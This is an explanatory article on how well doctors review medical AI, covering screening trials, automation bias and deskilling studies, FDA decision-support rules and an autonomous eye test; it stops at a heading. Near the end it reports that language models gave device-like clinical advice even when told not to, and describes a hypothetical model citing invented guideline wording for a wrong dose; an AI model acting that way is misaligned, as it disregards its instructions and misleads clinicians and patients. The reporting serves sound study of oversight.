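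*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* pools studies in which AI sorted the examinations, including some where it cleared the lowest-risk ones itself, and finds that the detection rate barely changed while recalls fell by 11%. Detection results were similar across the studies, but each study had set its threshold to preserve its programme's existing sensitivity. A hospital that uses the same software at the manufacturer's default threshold may get a different result.

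Screening programmes are moving more cautiously. ScienceBlog reports that several in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, mainly because they lack staff. In *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, NHS England announced in November 2026 that recruitment had started for EDITH, which will involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 British sites over three years. The trial will test whether one specialist instead of two can read most images. A specialist will still see every scan and NHS staff will make all clinical decisions, so even a very good result would not show what happens when no specialist sees a scan.

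### What the remaining reader adds

Radiologists in these programmes both find cancers in mammograms that the AI rated low-risk and dismiss false alarms among those it rated high-risk.

PRAIM gives the best figures for the first job. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of these women, sent 82 for biopsies and found 20 cancers, or one for about every 7,700 examinations. They took an average of 39 seconds over each examination, so if both readers were equally quick, they spent about 168 hours reading for each cancer found. For examinations without the normal tag, the same calculation gives about two and a half hours.

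The second look that found those 20 cancers also led to 94 needless recalls for each cancer found, compared with about six in the AI group as a whole. Even if reading took no time, the second look would be worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at least 94 times as bad as frightening a healthy woman and bringing her back for tests. Many people would say it is, especially if the cancer is aggressive. But the same radiologists could use those 168 hours to look more closely at the suspicious examinations.

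The 20 cancers are a minimum, because both the software and the radiologists may have missed others. Seeing the tag may also have made the radiologists less alert. In the control group, where they did not see it, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had tagged as normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. Automation bias, which a laboratory experiment has found in people reading mammograms, could explain the difference. However, the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of these women than the control group did, which does not suggest complacency. With so few cancers, the difference in detection could also be due to chance.

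Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may usefully "exploit" automation bias, since a radiologist who trusts the tag is less likely to recall a healthy woman. In the earlier formula, c falls along with f, and for examinations this safe that trade may be worthwhile. But the less a radiologist questions the tag, the weaker the case for having her read the examination.

If no radiologist read the examinations that AI rated low, the number of cancers a programme missed would depend on the software and its threshold. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, American radiologists found 0.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations that another tool rated low, over four times the German rate. These made up about 5% of the cancers they found, compared with about 1% in PRAIM's AI group. A programme would miss more if it cleared every examination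 that MASAI gave to a single reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested MASAI's software on Norwegian mammograms. Of the cancers found by screening, 12.9% received scores between 1 and 9 from the version used in the trial, and 6.5% did from a newer version.

Britain carries out about 2.1 million breast screenings a year. If software cleared 57% of them, about 1.2 million would have no human reader. If British women resembled the German ones, radiologists would have found roughly 150 cancers in those examinations. At the American rate, they would have found about 700.

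The radiologist's second job, dismissing false alarms, is harder to hand to AI. If roughly one in nine women in MASAI's AI group scored 10, the most suspicious score, that is about 110 in every 1,000. The radiologists recalled only 22 in every 1,000 across all scores, so they must have dismissed at least four in five of the examinations that scored 10. A programme that automatically recalled every woman with that score would have several times as many false alarms and would soon need more staff for follow-up tests. None of the trials let AI recall women by itself.

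A reader can also notice when the software gets worse, for instance after an update or when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. Reviewing only a sample of examinations would take less work, but it works badly when errors are this rare. If radiologists in PRAIM had read only a tenth of the examinations tagged normal, they would have found about two cancers. If the software had missed twice as many cancers, they would have found about four, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Running each new version on old mammograms from women known to have had cancer, as the Norwegian researchers did, would be more informative. This would catch a bad update before it affected anyone, but not a faulty new machine.

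### Who answers for a cancer rated low

Suppose the AI gives a woman's mammogram a low score of 4, one radiologist calls it normal, and a year later she finds a lump. If other radiologists can see nothing on the old images, as with most of the Swiss interval cancers, she probably has no claim against anyone. If the tumour was plainly visible, she can claim that the radiologist was careless, and the low score is only a partial excuse because the radiologist's job was to check it.

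She could also argue that a second radiologist would have seen the tumour. That complaint is about the programme, which chose to have only one radiologist read low-scoring examinations. MASAI would help the programme's defence in England, since a responsible body of doctors could point to a large randomised trial in which this arrangement found more cancers overall. The defence is weaker if the programme used different software or changed the cut-off for single reading from 9 to a score the trial had not tested.

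A high AI score can count against a radiologist who dismissed it. In the Norwegian data, about 45% of interval cancers had received the highest score, 10. If screening programmes keep the scores, lawyers for many of these women will find that warning. The radiologists may still have been right to dismiss it based on what they could see, as they are with most such scores, but mock jurors have judged radiologists harshly for disagreeing with a correct AI.

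If software alone had cleared the mammogram, the woman would have to claim against the programme or the software's maker. One missed cancer would prove little, because a programme that stops reading low-risk examinations accepts in advance that it will miss some. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI can replace human double reading, once the risks, benefits and legal implications have been assessed. A programme could also agree in advance to compensate women whose cancers were visible on mammograms the software cleared, whether or not anyone was careless. It might be able to afford this because it would pay for far fewer readings.

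## Experiments on doctors who check AI suggestions

A screening programme that replaces one of its two radiologists with AI relies on the other to notice when the AI is wrong. Screening trials give only a rough idea of how often the radiologist notices, because a cancer that both the radiologist and the AI missed may take years to appear. Experiments can measure how often doctors notice errors directly, by giving them suggestions that researchers know are wrong.

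### Wrong ratings on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 is normal and 5 strongly suggests cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

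| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which would mean needless tests for healthy women.

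The experiment compared how radiologists did with right and wrong AI suggestions, but not how they did without AI, so they might have made some of these mistakes anyway. Other studies have the same weakness. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee doctors, counts an answer as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have given the same answer without AI.

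An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews avoids this problem by having the same people read the same images with and without AI. Ten British breast-screening readers each read 60 examinations. Among the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked at these cancers for less time. The study was small and contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see, but it is better evidence that the AI itself made the readers less careful.

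Experience gave more protection in a test on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery, and the AI sometimes marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm. Of the scans it marked wrongly, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Experts may be more confident recognising a harmless variation in an artery than choosing between two neighbouring BI-RADS ratings. But each group gave only 30 ratings per condition, so the difference between the two studies may be partly due to chance.

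Doctors can be misled as easily by a colleague as by an AI system. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. This is a good reason for the two radiologists in a screening programme to read scans independently.

### Putting these radiologists into the review formula

The figures from Dratsch and colleagues fit the earlier formula, in which review lowers the error rate only if the AI's error rate e is above f / (c + f). Here c is the share of mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong, and f is the share rated incorrectly when it was right. For the very experienced radiologists, c is 45.5% and f is 100% − 82.3% = 17.7%, so the break-even is

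0.177 / (0.455 + 0.177) = about 28%

| Radiologists | c | f | Break-even | Error after review if e = 30% | Error after review if e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% | 38% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% | 36% | 22% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% | 29% | 20% |

In the experiment, 30% of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than they would have by copying every suggestion, and only by about one percentage point. If the AI had been wrong 5% of the time and the radiologists had behaved the same way, even the best group would have made four times as many errors as the AI.

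These figures make review look worse than it is. Ratings of 1 and 2 both mean no sign of cancer, so a radiologist who changes a correct 1 to a 2 does the patient no harm. If half of the very experienced group's spoiled ratings were of this kind, f would be about 9% and the break-even about 16%. The radiologists also knew their decisions would not affect patients, so they may have taken less care than usual. On the other hand, AI errors are rarer in a clinic, which may make them harder to catch.

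### Giving the AI too little weight

Doctors can also lose accuracy by undervaluing good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, updating a 2023 working paper), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked in four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probability for each possible disease added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

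The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their average performance. The radiologists moved their own estimates towards the AI's, which made them more accurate when the AI was very confident but less accurate when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their performance.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment, an error called automation neglect, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at.

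Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia, so the odds rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The AI then flags the X-ray, and its flags are also six times as common in patients with pneumonia. If the flag were independent evidence, she should multiply the odds by six again:

(6 × 6) to 9 = 36 to 9, a probability of 80%

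But if the AI is reacting to the same shadow, its flag gives her almost no new information and the probability is still about 40%. Now suppose she undervalues the AI and multiplies the odds by 2.5 instead of six, which gives 15 to 9, or about 63%. That is too low if the AI detected something she had missed, and too high if it detected only the shadow.

If radiologists only undervalued the AI, its predictions would still help them, though less than they should. But treating related evidence as independent can make radiologists less accurate with the AI than without it.

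Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculated who should read each case, given the accuracy of each arrangement and the cost of radiologists' time. They concluded that most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI. For example, a hospital could let the AI clear an X-ray with a predicted 1% chance of disease, and send one with a predicted 40% chance to a radiologist without showing her the prediction. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI.

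The argument for separating the cases depends on radiologists continuing to make these mistakes, and the researchers note that training or experience might reduce them. The AI came from a 2019 paper, and a better model would strengthen the case for leaving more X-rays to AI. A model that could also read the patient's history would remove an advantage the radiologists had in the experiment.

### Two years with the same tool

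Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists across over 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported at first, and 12% by the second year. When the AI found no clot, they agreed 97% of the time.

The higher agreement rate could mean that the radiologists had learned when the AI was right or that they had stopped checking. If more than 12% of the AI's flags in the second year were false, the radiologists must have accepted some of the false ones. Each radiologist was also reading nearly twice as many scans per month, which would have left less time to question the AI's flags. Patient mortality did not change, but it is a poor measure of such errors because a patient treated for a clot she does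 not have will usually survive.

Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's reported clots, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless they were reading very different scans, some of them must have judged the AI's reports poorly. A hospital could find out which ones by having experts re-read some of the disputed scans.

Doctors who check a system's suggestions may still not notice that it performs poorly overall. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor sees one alert at a time and usually doesn't hear about cases that raised no alert, so the hospital has to check the system's overall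 performance centrally.

### Physicians advised by language models

A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot. A language model may propose a diagnosis based on the patient's whole case, and checking it can take as much thought as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has improved detection in trials of mammography and colonoscopy but did little to help physicians in a trial of GPT-4. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

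In the GPT-4 trial, which Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 26 senior physicians and 24 trainees worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case on average and the others 565, a difference that could be due to chance. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were also close:

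| Who worked on the cases | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with their usual sources | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The physicians would have scored much higher by copying the model's answers. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed its correct suggestions because they had already made up their minds, but the trial did not measure why they gained so little. With only 50 physicians, it also could not rule out a benefit of up to eight percentage points. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what models can do, but it is still a useful warning that a better model does not automatically improve its user's performance.

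There have been other randomised trials of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, although Sánchez calls this the only one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later GPT-4 trial in which physicians improved modestly, and work suggesting larger gains when physicians had training in AI or when the AI was part of a collaborative process. In the copilot study's own simulated consultations, an AI made suggestions by voice while the physician was still questioning the patient. The study also reports signs of over-reliance. Advice this early may be more useful, but it gives the physician less chance to form her own opinion.

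The physicians who benefit most from a model may be the least able to catch its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), models diagnosed rare blood diseases from hospital admission records about as accurately as physicians. The models' lists of possible diagnoses significantly improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. When a model's answer was biased, much of that improvement disappeared, and having the model reason for longer did not solve the problem.

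Another recent randomised trial, also in Sánchez's review, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They could choose whether to consult a language model on each of six cases. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted a clinically significant error in the model's advice on three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the ones who received unaltered advice. The course evidently did not fully protect them from bad advice. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

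### Colonoscopies on days without AI

All these experiments measure doctors while they use AI. If relying on AI makes doctors worse at working without it, reviewers could gradually lose the skill they need to catch its mistakes. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In many randomised trials, AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen has helped doctors find more adenomas.

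*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the centres had the AI, they chose at random which days to use it. The researchers compared colonoscopies on the days without AI with those from the three months before it was introduced.

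| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma without AI fell from about 28% to about 22%. It fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors may mostly have been missing less dangerous growths.

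If this effect is real, it also casts doubt on some of the evidence for the AI. A trial that compared only the last two rows would appear to show an improvement of about three percentage points, although the doctors had found more adenomas before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the AI's benefit in this way.

The centres randomly chose which days to use AI, but the before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of eligible colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier,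 more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas even without AI. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not check whether the doctors had hurried.

The patients may have differed too. The researchers did not know why 37% of them had been referred, which limits how well the analysis could adjust for such differences. Chance may also explain part of the largest fall, which was at a centre where the detection rate had started unusually high, at 39.7%. Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill within three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

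A Norwegian trial supports the idea of a change in habits. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

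| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than before they had it. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with odds of finding a growth anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher than before. The Polish study's estimated fall of 31% is outside that range, but the two studies used different software and counted different growths.

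Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors may look less carefully while AI is part of their routine and recover once it is gone. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them look for growths. A temporary lapse would be less worrying than a lost skill, but it would still be dangerous if the AI broke down. It could also be dangerous while the AI was working, if the doctor stopped looking at the parts of the screen it had not marked.

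The Norwegian trial is less reassuring about beginners. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. That phase also came, on average, well over a year after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. All seven had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so the trial cannot show what happens to someone who learns with AI from the start. A radiologist interviewed for *From resistance to reliance* (Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 2026) compared learning that way to learning to drive only in automatic cars. Of the 18 radiologists in that study, seven raised the risk of over-reliance, mostly as a future problem, while one thought AI would make radiologists more alert because they would want to catch its mistakes.

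### Attempts to keep review effective

One common proposal is for doctors to decide before they see the AI's output. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) uses data from seven clinical studies in which each clinician gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. The first diagnosis shows what the clinician would have decided alone, so a hospital that records all three answers can count how often clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's suggestion and how often they corrected a wrong one.

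It is less clear that deciding first improves the final decision. In one part of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists assessed patients without AI and then with it, and the researchers found no evidence that the order affected diagnostic quality. A doctor who has committed to an answer may also defend it against a correct suggestion, which would worsen the under-use of AI that the researchers found. But in the German screening study, software warned radiologists after they had called a suspicious mammogram normal, and the warnings led to additional cancer diagnoses.

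Another proposal is to show doctors how uncertain the AI's suggestions are. Dratsch recommended this in comments published by RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, along with teaching doctors how the system reaches its suggestions and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test any of these remedies. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues saw probabilities and still became less accurate when the AI's prediction was uncertain. It might be better to hide the prediction in those cases, as Agarwal and colleagues' proposal for dividing up the work would often do.

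Explanations may not help either. Sánchez warns that most explanations of an AI output are approximations produced afterwards, which can persuade a doctor without helping her judge whether the output is correct. When given explanations, fraud analysts similarly became more confident but no more accurate. Language models write more fluent explanations than the programs those analysts used, but *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) notes that earlier research mostly scored the models' diagnoses and neglected how their explanations influenced physicians.

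Regular practice without AI did not prevent a decline in the Polish doctors' detection. The AI was off for nearly half of their colonoscopies in the later period, and detection had fallen in those procedures. Sánchez proposes regularly testing how well doctors perform unaided, which would at least reveal a decline, though he acknowledges that nobody has yet validated such tests as a safety measure.

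Hospitals could also insert known errors into the AI's output, as the EU's data protection supervisor recommends for automated decisions in general. The experiments with wrong advice show that planted errors can be used to measure how often doctors are misled, but they did not test whether doctors who expect such errors become more careful over several months. They might, because they would encounter mistakes more often. A hospital would have to remove each planted error before it could affect a patient.

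The measurement itself takes many cases. Suppose a radiologist catches about half of the AI's errors. To estimate her correction rate to within ten percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 / 0.1)² = 96 planted errors

If one case in 100 contains a planted error and she reads 50 cases a day, this takes 9,600 cases, or 192 working days. By then the hospital may have updated the software. Ten radiologists together would read that many cases in about four weeks. A hospital can therefore use planted errors to learn fairly quickly whether its review works overall, but not which radiologists have stopped checking.

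## US and EU rules on reviewers, and an eye test approved without one

Experiments suggest that doctors often miss an AI system's mistakes, but American law can still exempt software from regulation because a doctor is there to check it. Software that helps diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device in the US, and its maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is not a device if it meets four conditions, one of which is that the clinician can review the reasons for its advice. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires makers of high-risk systems to provide for human oversight in addition to their other duties.

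### Four conditions for escaping device regulation

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on how the agency reads the exemption. Software must meet all four conditions:

| Condition | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors | Software that uses a radiologist's written report | Software that marks abnormalities on the scan |
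| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Software that uses a single blood-glucose result | Software that uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | A list of asthma drugs for a doctor to consider | An insulin-dose calculator for patients |
| The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them | A ranked list of cancer drugs with the full study reports | A ranked list of depression treatments without them |

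Because of the first condition, a tool that flags brain bleeds or scores mammograms is a device even if two radiologists check every result. Human review affects whether software is a device mainly when the software works from records and text.

The FDA recommends that makers meet the review condition by telling clinicians what information the software uses, how it was developed and tested, and what is missing from the patient's record. One FDA example is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, based on the radiologist's report. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the doctor has enough time and training to assess the evidence. The software still doesn't meet the condition, partly because the doctor cannot find out which variables most influenced the recommendation.

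The condition concerns what a doctor could check, and the guidance sets no minimum time for a review. A tool could apparently keep its exemption even if doctors accepted 99 out of 100 suggestions without opening a source.

The FDA makes an exception for urgent decisions because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, even if it clearly explains the basis for its output. The agency cites automation bias, which it says increases when people have no time to consider other information. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls this controversial because doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and notes that the FDA's only source is an aeronautics paper from 2004. That paper is weak support for a rule about doctors. Newer experiments confirm that doctors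 over-rely on AI, but the one with wrong mammogram ratings did not test whether time pressure makes this worse.

### What the FDA relaxed in 2026

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. It replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January.

| Software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one recommendation instead of a list | A device | The FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
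| Gives a patient's risk of a specific disease | A device | The FDA will not enforce the rules in some cases, such as a long-term risk of heart disease, but will if the software predicts an event within 24 hours |
| Advises on urgent decisions | A device | Still a device |

The first two changes are promises not to enforce the rules. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA still thinks software with a single output fails the third condition, so it could withdraw the promise later. They also ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score that nobody has properly validated could mislead a doctor.

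A doctor may also be more likely to accept a single recommendation without thinking, because she only has to agree with it rather than choose from a list. But according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the old rule seemed to make developers list several options even when only one was right. Adding treatments that no careful doctor would choose does not make her review more genuine. Covington's better objection is that the new guidance does not explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

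The FDA now also accepts a more general summary of how the software works and tells makers to put the most relevant information first. Doctors are more likely to read a short explanation, but it may leave out the detail that would have exposed a mistake.

### Reviewing the basis of a language model's answer

A language model that answers a doctor's questions from a patient's notes could meet the first three conditions, or fall under the FDA's promise not to enforce them. Lawyers disagree about the fourth. In *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026), Orrick reads the guidance as covering some generative AI, provided clinicians can understand and verify its logic and data. McDermott warns in *FDA loosens the reins* that proper review may require access to the training data. Covington finds that the guidance does not directly address AI, including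 chatbots for clinicians and AI-generated prescription renewals, which Utah is testing under waivers of state rules.

Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous*, argues that language models fail the review condition for three reasons:

- The real basis of an answer is a series of probability calculations that a clinician cannot usefully inspect. If she asks the model for its reasons, she gets another output, not a record of those calculations.
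- A source that the model cites may not exist, or may not support the claim.
- The model usually gives one confident answer, which hides how uncertain it was.

A doctor can check the evidence a colleague gives for his advice without inspecting his brain, so hidden calculations alone should not rule out a review of software's advice. The FDA takes a similar approach in its example of cancer-drug software, which passes because it supplies the studies, identifies those that best match the patient and explains how it ranked the drugs.

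False citations are a more serious problem, although a doctor can sometimes catch them easily. In a case that Xu invented, a model recommends 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day and supports the dose with guideline wording that does not exist. The doctor is in a hurry and approves it, and the patient bleeds severely. The drug's prescribing information recommends 2.5 mg for patients who meet at least two of three criteria:

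| Criterion for the lower dose | Xu's patient |
|---|---|
| Aged 80 or over | 82 |
| Weighs 60 kg or less | 58 kg |
| Serum creatinine (a measure of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more | 1.7 mg/dL |

The patient meets all three. A doctor who opened the prescribing information could have found the mistake in a minute or two without knowing how the model worked.

The answer to an open question is much harder to check. If a model proposes a rare disease to explain a dozen symptoms, the doctor can verify every source it cites and still not know which other diseases it failed to consider. The FDA also recommends describing the studies that validated the software, but no single study can cover everything doctors might ask a general-purpose model. The case for the exemption is therefore weak for a general diagnostic chatbot but good for a tool that only checks doses against approved labels.

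Doctors can still use a general chatbot for medical advice. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) found that two popular models readily gave the kind of advice that would make software a medical device, although the FDA had not authorised any language model for that purpose. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that the models did so even when told not to, and most often in simulated emergencies, when the FDA thinks a doctor has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. A model's legal status depends on its intended use, so a company that does not market its chatbot for clinical decisions may stay outside the device rules even if doctors use it that way.

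In 2025, Prof Valmed became the first language-model system certified in Europe as a medium-risk medical device, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*. It uses a ChatGPT model to search a curated database of guidelines and published research, which should make its sources easier to check. But treating software as a medical device does not guarantee good evidence. The same article cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had approved by August 2024. Of these, 24% had no clinical performance study, and only 2% of the investigations were randomised trials.

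### An eye test that no specialist reads

In April 2018, LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. The software analyses photographs, so the FDA would have regulated it as a medical device even if a specialist read each one. Because no specialist did, its maker had to show that the software was accurate enough by itself.

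The system detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. An employee at a primary care clinic takes four photographs of the patient's retinas. The software checks within seconds whether they are clear enough, and may prompt the employee to retake them or widen the patient's pupils with drops. It then reports whether the patient has more than mild disease, which includes swelling at the centre of the retina. A patient with a positive result goes to an eye specialist, who examines her before deciding on any treatment. A patient with a negative result should have another check in a year.

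Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on people with diabetes who had no known retinopathy. Some of the researchers worked for IDx, the maker. They enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, where existing staff operated the system after four hours' training. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes and scans showing the thickness of the retina. An independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images, and the researchers compared its grades with the software's results for the 819 people who had both:

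| Reading centre's grade | AI reported disease | AI reported no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| No disease or mild disease | 65 | 556 | 621 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. The data are compatible with a sensitivity of about 82% to 91%, so the true figure could be below the target. Another 40 people lacked a complete grade from the reading centre. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

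The missed cases were mostly less urgent. The fuller set of tests found sight-threatening disease in 51 people, and the software detected 47 of these cases. It gave no result for 33 people because their photographs were too poor. Ten of them had more than mild disease, so a clinic should not treat a failed test as a negative one.

An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points more than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that the clinic staff's photographs were less clear and that the reading centre had better images to compare them with. They also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into patients' eyes detected 33% to 73% of cases by the same grading standard. The software's sensitivity was higher, but those studies examined different patients.

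The software tests for one disease, but a specialist might notice others. In the trial, it did not flag six people with a possible sign of glaucoma, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them had some form of the disease.

### Why this task could do without a reader

The strongest reason for using the test is that many patients never see a specialist. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have more than mild disease and 45% of patients see a specialist who never misses a case. The specialist finds

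200 × 0.45 = 90 cases

If all 1,000 take the AI test during an ordinary clinic visit, it finds

200 × 0.872 = about 174 cases

The less accurate test finds nearly twice as many cases because more people take it. But patients still need a specialist for treatment. If only half of those with a correct positive result go to their appointment, 87 get help, slightly fewer than before. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed eye screening to 100%. In breast screening, by contrast, radiologists already read the mammograms of every woman who attends, so removing the radiologists saves their time but does not by itself bring in more women.

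The primary care doctors available to review the results would also have been poor reviewers. They may not feel comfortable judging retinal photographs, so they would probably correct few of the software's mistakes and could overrule some of its right answers. Sending every photograph to a remote specialist would avoid this, but the patient might leave the clinic before the result arrived.

The question is also narrow, and ophthalmologists have an established scale for answering it, so the software's errors are easier to measure than a chatbot's. False positives do limited harm because, although a healthy patient loses time and may worry, the specialist's examination should prevent unnecessary treatment.

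A person therefore still reviews the positive results, but nobody routinely checks the negative ones. A clinic could have specialists examine a sample of the people who test negative. In the trial, about 4% of people with a negative result had more than mild disease, so specialists who examined 500 of them would find about 22 missed cases. If an update doubled the miss rate, they would find about 43, which is enough of an increase to notice. Sampling is less useful in breast screening, where missed cancers are much rarer.

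### The maker accepts liability

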